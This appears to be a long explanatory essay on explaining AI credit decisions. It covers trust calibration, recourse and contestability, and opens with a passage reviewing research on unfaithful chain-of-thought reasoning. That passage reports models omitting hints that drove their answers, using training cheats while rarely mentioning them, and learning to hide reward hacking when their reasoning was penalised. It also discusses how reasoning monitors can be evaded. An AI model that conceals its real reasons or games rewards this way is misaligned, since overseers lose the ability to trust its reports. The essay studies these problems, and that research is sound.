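People can follow a language model's written reasoning without technical training, and producing it doesn't require separate software that approximates the model. But the reasoning may omit what determined the decision. Researchers usually test for this by adding something to the question to influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

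*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations reflect how they reached their answers. In one test, the researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers checked, only one mentioned the bias. The models also gave answers that matched social stereotypes and justified them with other details from the question. This should concern lenders, since a model could reject an applicant because of her name and plausibly cite her income as the reason.

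Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which produce long reasoning before answering any difficult question. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

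Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to use it almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

The results of later tests depend heavily on what influenced the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* also describes another study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

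Models can leave out influences even when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued well for each answer, which suggests that a preference for "yes" had determined their answers. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern on 13 per cent of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode on only 0.04 per cent. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 25 per cent, because Anthropic counted only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, while this experiment counted contradictions among all the pairs.

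A model's final answer can also differ from its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how far the two diverge in reasoning models that anyone can download. If a bank withholds the reasoning and sends a refused applicant only the short explanation at the end, her letter may omit an influence that appears in the reasoning.

### The effect of training on the reasoning

If developers penalise a model for writing about bad behaviour, it may learn to stop mentioning the behaviour without stopping it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an example from a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

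*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

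Someone judging the model by its vocabulary would have thought the training was working. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

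Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability that didn't exist when Google released the model. A model with a high score could probably learn to hide things in its reasoning if its training rewarded that, though the score doesn't mean that it already does.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

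Someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour doesn't need a complete account of each decision. If a model takes five shortcuts during a long programming task, and each has an independent 36.4 per cent chance of going unmentioned, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the model will mention at least one. That may be enough for the monitor to raise the alarm. The monitor loses this advantage if the model consistently omits the same kind of shortcut. The applicant is in a worse position, because she needs the reasons for one decision and can't replace a missing reason with someone else's.

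Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model can't do the task without it. If a hint simply names the answer, a model can follow it without writing anything about it. If the model has to solve several equations to find out what the hint means, it probably needs to write down the steps, which the monitor can read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints of this kind in 2025 and found that models almost always revealed that they had used them.

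This favours monitoring for long tasks that require planning, such as writing software, running experiments or getting around a security control. Monitoring helps less with quick judgements, because a language model can mark down an application for the applicant's surname without any intermediate steps. The bank would do better to change the surnames in a thousand files, run the model again and compare the results. Monitoring can be useful even without full faithfulness. However, *Lie to Me* describes research in which models seemed faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors. The size of this problem varied sharply between families of models.

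### When to rely on each kind of explanation

A bank can check many explanations itself because it can run its model as often as it likes. The applicant usually can't run the model, so she depends on the bank to tell her whether the relevant conditions hold.

| Explanation | What it can reliably show | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | How any change would affect the score | The bank applied this rule and nobody overrode the result |
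| Counterfactual | The result for the exact case it describes | The bank has run the model on that case. For similar cases, it must also say how far the approval extends |
| LIME or gradient | The effect of small changes | The score changes smoothly around the applicant's case. For LIME, the linear model also fits well |
| SHAP | How to divide the gap between her score and the comparison group's | The bank names the group. Predicting the effect of a change also requires a model known to be simple |
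| Sufficient rule | The result for other people who meet its conditions | The rule holds without exception, or the model is known to be simple |
| Principal reasons | Which factors counted most against her | The method used to choose them is faithful to the model, and the bank says whom it compared her with |
| Written reasoning | Steps that the model needed to reach its answer | The task is too hard to do without them, training put no pressure on the reasoning, and changing a fact in the file changes the result as the text implies |

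## Whether people place their trust better

A loan officer who sees a clear explanation may follow a credit system's advice more often, whether or not the advice is good. Information can therefore make people trust a system more without helping them tell when to trust it. The evidence that explanations increase trust is stronger than the evidence that they help people judge when to trust.

### Well-placed trust

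The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be trust that is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", rather than more trust. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) observes that British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever while the public said it trusted them less. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and publication doesn't reliably prevent deception. Officials who know the public will read their reports may write evasive ones, and readers can be overwhelmed by claims they can't test. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source, ask questions and check the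 answers.

By this standard, a letter that lists the two missed payments the bank has on file is useful to an applicant, because she can compare it with her own records. She can't check a feature attribution of −0.4 for income. She also can't check the error rates in a hundred-page system card, so she has to rely on an auditor or a journalist, and then needs some reason to trust them.

Misplaced trust doesn't help the person who places it, but O'Neill points out in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* that it can be quite valuable to people who want to dupe others. A bank with a poor credit model might prefer to give applicants a persuasive explanation rather than one that lets them find the model's mistakes.

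*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines warranted trust in a way researchers can test: the system's trustworthiness has to cause the trust. Suppose doctors trust an accurate diagnostic tool because it has an attractive screen. Their trust is unwarranted, even though the tool is good, because they would go on trusting it if its accuracy fell. A researcher could test this by measuring the doctors' trust, making the tool less accurate and measuring their trust again.

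People can have warranted trust in a system because its reasoning matches their idea of good reasoning, or because it has performed well in tests and in use. Explanations of decisions mainly offer evidence about reasoning, and published test results about performance. Jacovi and colleagues add that people need to know what good reasoning looks like as well as understand the system's reasoning. Someone who doesn't know how an expert would assess a tumour can't tell from even the clearest explanation whether the system assessed it well.

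### Counting good and bad acceptances

To measure whether trust is well placed, researchers give people tasks with known answers and record whether they accept the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer might review 100 old applications with an AI that gives correct advice on 80 and wrong advice on 20. She decides correctly whenever she accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

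| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that helps her spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Correct advice rejected | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| All advice accepted | 74 | 90 | 76 |
| Right decisions | 74 | 74 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises her acceptance rate from 74 to 90 per cent, but she makes no more right decisions. She accepts 90 per cent of the advice whether it is correct or wrong, so her trust no longer depends on the AI's reliability. The explanation that helps her spot errors barely changes how often she accepts advice, but it leads to 14 more right decisions. Without that explanation, she would do better to accept all the advice, which would make her right 80 times.

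These counts can exaggerate the AI's influence, because the officer might have made the same decision without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's own decision already agreed with the advice. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice. Over-reliance then means switching from a right answer to a wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. For estimates such as prices, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

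|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone values a flat at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and then settles on $1 million, she has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. A high weight is good only if the prediction was more accurate than her first estimate.

### The early experiments

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and the rest saw the original grades as well.

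The information affected trust among learners who got a lower grade than they had expected. On a scale from 0 to 6, their trust averaged 3.02 if they saw only the grade, 3.72 if they also read about the procedure, and 2.77 if they read about the procedure and saw the original grades. Trust among the other learners did not vary significantly. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for neither too little nor too much transparency. But each group had only 30 to 39 people, and the experiment measured only how much they trusted the system, so learners who trusted it less after seeing the original grades may have had good reason to.

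*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use a model they can read. In four online experiments, 3,800 people predicted apartment prices. Everyone saw the same apartments and the model's predictions, but only some saw its formula, which used either two features or eight. The formula was the entire model, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the results.

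People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, though on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

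The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the strange layout, and their later experiments support this. People who saw the formula corrected mistakes better when they had estimated all the prices before learning about the model. When a message pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

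Rudin expects judges to notice what a readable model leaves out. These participants often didn't, but a judge who uses the same three-rule model every week would have more chance to learn its weaknesses than someone seeing a formula for the first time.

People can add little to the work of an AI that is much more accurate than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as its participants. The AI correctly judged whether reviews were positive or negative 84 per cent of the time, while people working alone were right on 87 per cent of beer reviews and 85 per cent of book reviews. About 100 crowdworkers took part in each version of the experiment. They earned five cents for each right answer and a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

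In a pilot study, explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer slightly improved people's decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table. Highlighting the evidence for both possible answers weakened this effect. The main study produced similar patterns. People who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence already did better than people or the AI alone, so the explanations had to improve on a much simpler display that was already helpful.

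Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried making people think for themselves first, for example by having them answer before seeing the AI's advice. This can reduce over-reliance, but people don't enjoy it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes the finding that, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by asking users which one they trusted would probably pick a worse one.

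### Results across many studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The relationship is real but weak, since explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result is little evidence of whether people trusted the right systems.

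Other meta-analyses looked at how well people did their tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they cite, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate on photographs of birds, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help.

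*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides the most direct test, because it compares people who received AI advice and an explanation with people who received only the advice. Across 7,706 participants, the explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point. Compared with no help, advice and explanation together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, or about five points, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice.

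Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference. In a separate experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that feature-based and example-based explanations did not improve any form of reliance, whether shown separately or together.

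Explanations can affect trust even when the average is near zero. In the invented table, the persuasive explanation greatly changed the officer's behaviour, but her accuracy stayed at 74 per cent. Averages can also hide differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) presents the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages to distinguish their effects, and concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

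The most recent meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than alone, and the improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But the explanations may not have caused the difference, since those experiments may also have used different tasks or better models.

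The comparison is also with people working alone, so it can't show whether people using AI learned to reject bad advice. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, an explanation that persuades her to follow it will improve her results. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people using AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

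### Explanations written by language models

A feature attribution looks technical, so a reader may realise that she doesn't understand it, whereas a language model's explanation reads like the work of a competent colleague. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a neuroradiology study of explanations written by GPT-4. People took detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to the model even when its recommendations were wrong. O'Neill would expect this when people can't check what they read. A doctor could check a claim about a shadow on a scan, but she has less reason to look when the explanation is fluent.

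Changing when and how explanations appear might help. *Adjust for Trust* tests showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that she is then more likely to read them critically. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users check the advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. With such checks, loan officers would take longer over each application, so the system would save the bank less time.

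### Information about the system

The effect of an accuracy figure, which should help a loan officer judge how often to expect mistakes, depends on its wording. In an experiment described in Hunsicker, König and Langer's *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), people accepted an AI's advice more often when told that the AI was 80 per cent accurate than when told that it made errors 20 per cent of the time. People given no figure accepted the advice most often.

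Disclosing the accuracy therefore seems to have reduced trust. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether that was an improvement. It would be if the people who weren't given a figure had assumed that the AI was nearly always right, but if their trust already roughly matched its 80 per cent accuracy, disclosure would have made trust too low.

Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organisation, where greater accuracy meant less transparency. Describing performance as an accuracy rate or an error rate affected how trustworthy participants found the systems, but not which one they chose. They favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Since wording can change how trustworthy the same system seems, a rule that requires companies to publish accuracy figures should probably also specify how to express them.

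Documentation may influence people less than who wrote it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped researchers create a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. Participants valued its descriptions of data sources, calculations and limitations, but these had little effect on whether they intended to use it. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit. Who built a tool is a reasonable clue to their motives, but by Jacovi and colleagues' test, the participants' trust would be unwarranted if it stayed the same when the calculations were wrong.

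People may also pay less attention to information about the AI than to the case they are deciding. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people used an AI to help decide on loans. Participants prioritized the details of the loan, then the explanations, and lastly information about the AI.

The most encouraging evidence for system-level information comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments with experts who had a financial incentive to predict well. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Some first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, which helped them judge their own ability more accurately and so delegate more often and more effectively. The explanation may have helped because the experts had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any advice, so it couldn't bias them towards a particular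 answer.

However, people may pay less attention when the system they use is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and with worse results than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Disclosing that AI was involved can raise or lower trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Logg in which people who knew nothing about a prediction's quality followed it more if it appeared to come from an algorithm than from a person. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. These results are compatible because the first concerns trust in a prediction and the second concerns trust in the person who used AI. A professor who admits using AI to grade essays may lose her students' trust,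 but that loss is justified only if the AI made her grading worse.

### From paid participants to loan applicants

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model doesn't measure trust if the task is trivial. The crowdworkers who judged beer reviews spent about 17 seconds on each one and risked losing five cents. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to see a borrower default, and she doesn't find out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Laboratory experiments may therefore make learning when an AI is reliable look easier than it is in practice.

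Professionals may also do better than experiments with crowdworkers suggest. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But professionals can over-rely on AI too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they were given wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Laboratory experiments are good evidence that such mistakes can happen and of what causes them, but poor evidence of how often they happen in a hospital or a bank.

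Surveys and experiments sometimes give different results because they measure different things. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, reports that researchers usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching what they do. O'Neill noticed a similar gap between what people tell pollsters and how they live. People who say they distrust companies still drink tap water, although they could boil it or buy bottled water. She concludes that their behaviour is better evidence of trust than their answers.

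But she adds that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no choice. This limits what anyone can learn about loan applicants' trust in credit models. An applicant can't accept or reject a model's advice as a loan officer can, and if every lender uses a similar model, applying for a loan doesn't show trust in it. Kizilcec's learners were closer to the applicant's position than the crowdworkers were, since they had to live with their grades, but he could only ask them how they felt.

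A bank could look instead at what people do after a refusal. If its letters help applicants place their trust well, those it refused by mistake should challenge the decision more often than those it refused correctly. If both groups challenge decisions less often after the bank revises its letters, the new letters may only be more persuasive.

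## Whether an affected person can change or overturn a decision

The refused applicant in the running example scored 1.7 when she needed 2.6. If she accepts the refusal and seeks recourse by saving another $3,000 and reapplying, she needs to know what the bank would accept. If she contests the refusal, she needs evidence that the bank should have approved her original application.

### Changes a person can make

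An accurate counterfactual can be useless. The bank's formula would approve the applicant if she had no missed payments, but she can't go back and pay on time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore count only changes to features that are actionable. Income and debt are actionable, but age isn't. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear models such as scorecards, their software finds the cheapest feasible change:

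minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x stands for the person's current features, a for the changes to them, f for the model, +1 for approval, and A(x) for the set of changes the person can make. The software can also list several options. In one example, a refused applicant could get the loan by cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

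The software can also prove that a person has no options. Ordinary counterfactual software can't, because it may miss options that exist. Suppose a lender requires applicants to meet five conditions, including never having been bankrupt. Someone who has been bankrupt can read the whole rule and still have no recourse. A lender or auditor could run the search for every refused applicant and report how many have no way to qualify, which no single refusal letter would reveal. They should also report how hard the required changes are, because recourse technically exists even when someone earning $50,000 would need to earn $1 million to qualify.

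### Changes that affect other features

Counterfactuals usually change one feature and hold the rest still, but people's finances don't work that way. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A counterfactual would tell her to earn $100,000 or raise her balance to $30,000. But if people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance:

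85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

She therefore needs less than half the raise that the counterfactual suggested. Side effects can also make advice fail. If a lender rewards both income and years in the current job, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more could lower her score. Karimi and colleagues propose recommending actions instead of target values, after calculating what else each action would change. This requires a causal model of applicants' finances, and lenders rarely know enough to build a complete one.

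### Advice that expires

An applicant may spend years following advice while the lender updates its model. The pass mark can also shift as others improve their applications, especially when places or funds are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) therefore proposes advice designed to stay valid for a chosen period.

Advice on how to overturn a decision can itself cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree makes people better programmers, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they already are. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, some will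 use tools that generate activity automatically, and the retrained model will learn to ignore activity.

In a simulation based on college admissions data, König and colleagues retrained a model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed such advice. Acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80 per cent. This is closer to a bad case than an average one, because the researchers made the sign of ability easier to change than its cause. Advice to change only the causes of ability remained effective in all their experiments.

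Even changing a cause can fail, though. In another of their examples, 55 out of every 100 applicants with a degree are qualified, which is enough for the company to accept them all. Then 50 rejected applicants get degrees, but only nine become qualified as a result. Now 64 of the 150 people with degrees are qualified, or 43 per cent, and the company's retrained model rejects the whole group. König and colleagues recommend suggesting only changes that are likely to make the person qualified, which would rule out suggesting a degree here. For moral reasons, Vredenburgh wanted lenders to give similar advice. A bank could also promise to honour its letters for two years and bear the cost if its model changes.

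### Explanation cards

Applicants can also misread advice that is correct. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she would reach that balance at 34. The bank's advice was based on changing only her balance, but her plan also changes her income and age. She is relying on assumptions that only the bank can check. An explanation card is a document in which the bank has to tell her whether those assumptions are true.

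| Her assumption | What the bank must state | How she could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More will also do | Whether it would approve every balance above $14,000, and higher incomes too | She saves $15,000 and the bank refuses her |
| The advice will hold when she is 34 | The ranges of age, income and other features within which $14,000 is enough | The approval range ends at 33 |
| Similar people need similar changes | The range of applicants for whom the same increase works | A friend with $4,500 adds $10,000 and the bank refuses him |

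For the second assumption, the bank looks for a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each feature, with the recommended case between them, such that

f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

where f(x) is the score and t is the pass mark. It then puts the limits into plain language. The card might tell her that $14,000 is enough if she earns at least $48,000 and is no older than 33. She would then know to save faster or ask for different advice.

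Günther and colleagues made a sample card using a simple model trained on old German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, a larger sum would also work, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account too, so this warning could save the applicant wasted effort. The card gives no reason why a checking account should count against anyone.

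A card describes the bank's current model. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant turns 34, a card that was accurate when issued won't protect her, so each card should carry an expiry date. Applicants may also misread the cards, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Cards also don't resolve Pamuk's objection that such advice increases an institution's power over people who have to follow it.

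### What counts as a wrong decision

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs a standard for calling it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define two, and one is normative correctness. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what the bank cares about, which is whether she would repay. If y is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, the normatively correct decision is d* = y.

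The bank can't know y in advance, so it has to accept some risk. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays. The epistemically correct decision is to approve the loan if p(x) is above a threshold τ, set by the bank, and refuse it otherwise. The bank doesn't know p(x) either, so it uses a model's estimate and the data in its files, and both may be wrong.

Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent. If people with an applicant's features repay 70 per cent of the time, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she is one of those who would have repaid. If they repay 85 per cent of the time but the model estimates 75 per cent, the refusal is epistemically wrong. These standards produce four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds first:

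| Level | What is wrong with the refusal | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Evidence the bank neglected, though it can't prove this in advance |
| Epistemic | Her true features meet the bank's threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The bank decides wrongly about her or someone very similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
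| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone very similar, even if the decisions are right | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Both definitions hold the bank to its own goals. This helps the applicant, because the bank can't easily reject standards it has chosen. But a bank that demanded near-certain repayment could refuse almost everyone and still be "correct" by these definitions. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, such as discrimination.

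### Errors somewhere nearby

In the German data, Freiesleben and colleagues found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. The counterfactual showed that the model would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make a loan easier to get, so the model is probably wrong about at least one of these requests, and the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

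They prove the general point with an artificial model. Suppose the bank's threshold for a loan is a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The model estimates a person's true chance, x, as 2x when x is below 50 per cent and as 2 − 2x otherwise. It estimates 40 per cent for an applicant whose true chance is 20 per cent, and correctly refuses him. A counterfactual shows that a very similar applicant, with a true chance of 26 per cent, would get an estimate of 52 per cent and a loan. Lending to the second applicant would be an error, but that is no reason to lend to the first.

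LIME and anchors have the same limitation. For an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 60 per cent, LIME would show that the model's estimate falls as borrowers become safer. That is absurd, yet the model makes the right decision for everyone within ten points of this applicant. For an applicant at 55 per cent, an anchor would show that the model approves everyone between 25 and 75 per cent. The model is right to approve this applicant, even though it would also wrongly approve someone at 49 per cent.

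An error in a similar case is still a reason to review a decision, and figures on the model's overall performance can strengthen that reason. The model that refused the 1,344-mark loan was right in 68 per cent of test cases. Since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks, a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often. The model also refused 26 per cent of the good risks, compared with 7 per cent for a simpler model. These figures give the applicant better grounds for doubt than the counterfactual does, though they don't prove that her refusal was a mistake.

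### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. In general, the chance is at least

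min(share that approve, share that refuse)

provided her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. This minimum hides which way the models lean. It is 5 per cent both for someone whom only five models refuse and for someone whom only five approve, although the first has a much stronger case. The bank should therefore report the split itself.

Wrong data are easier to contest. If one of the two missed payments recorded for the applicant in the running example belongs to someone else, correcting the record raises her score from 1.7 to 2.2, and the bank would still refuse her. If neither is hers, her score rises to 2.7, and the bank would have to withdraw the refusal or contradict its own model. She needs to see the data the bank used and to test corrections on the model, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

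The third kind is evidence that the bank failed to consider. Suppose the bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 70 per cent of people with the applicant's record repay. She shows that she missed her payments because she was in hospital. If 90 per cent of people with the same record and a similar explanation repay, the bank should approve her. But it may have no figures on such people, in which case she has to persuade someone to use their judgement.

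More evidence can also hurt applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision-makers who use extra evidence as well as possible make no more wrong decisions on average, but their proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a bank requires at least an 80 per cent chance of repayment. It approves 100 people who each have an 85 per cent chance, and 15 default. If new evidence shows that 50 of them have a 95 per cent chance and the other 50 have a 75 per cent chance, the bank refuses the second group. Its wrong decisions rise from 15 to about 40, mostly because it refuses people who would have repaid. The bank may still prefer this, since a default costs it more than a lost customer.

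Each kind of evidence draws on information about both the system and the individual decision:

| Evidence | System-level information | Decision-level information |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing models | Whether equally good models exist, and why the bank chose this one | How those models split on her application |
| Wrong data | What data the system uses and where they come from | The values it used for her, and the result with corrected values |
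| Neglected evidence | What the system leaves out, and the bank's threshold | How far she fell short; she supplies the evidence herself |

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this. Training many models and answering individual queries would cost the bank money, but checking the data on file is comparatively cheap.

### Disputes about credit data

Such checks would matter to many people. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five Americans had a verified error in their credit report. One in 20 had an error serious enough that they could be denied a loan or charged more for it. The center, an advocacy group, says tens of millions of people dispute their records with the credit bureaus each year.

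The law requires a credit bureau to conduct a reasonable investigation of a dispute. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the bureaus do little more than forward the dispute, with a two- or three-digit code, to the lender or debt collector that supplied the data, and accept its reply. They do this even when the person has a court judgment in her favour, so she can have the right kind of evidence without anyone considering it.

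People can also complain to the CFPB, which passes complaints to the companies and publishes the outcomes. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022) reports that the three big bureaus gave relief, such as correcting a record, in nearly 25 per cent of the complaints covered in 2019 and less than 2 per cent in 2021. ProPublica found that Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2024 to less than 1 per cent in 2025, after the government weakened the CFPB.

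The credit bureaus blame poor-quality complaints. *Credit reporting our obligation to consumers* (2022), from their trade association, CDIA, cites research in which 45 per cent of submissions appeared to use a template. CDIA takes this as a sign that credit repair companies were involved, many of which try to remove accurate records. TransUnion, whose relief rate roughly halved in 2025, told ProPublica that it now redirects poorly documented complaints from third parties. However, the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found that the bureaus' filters for such complaints also caught legitimate ones.

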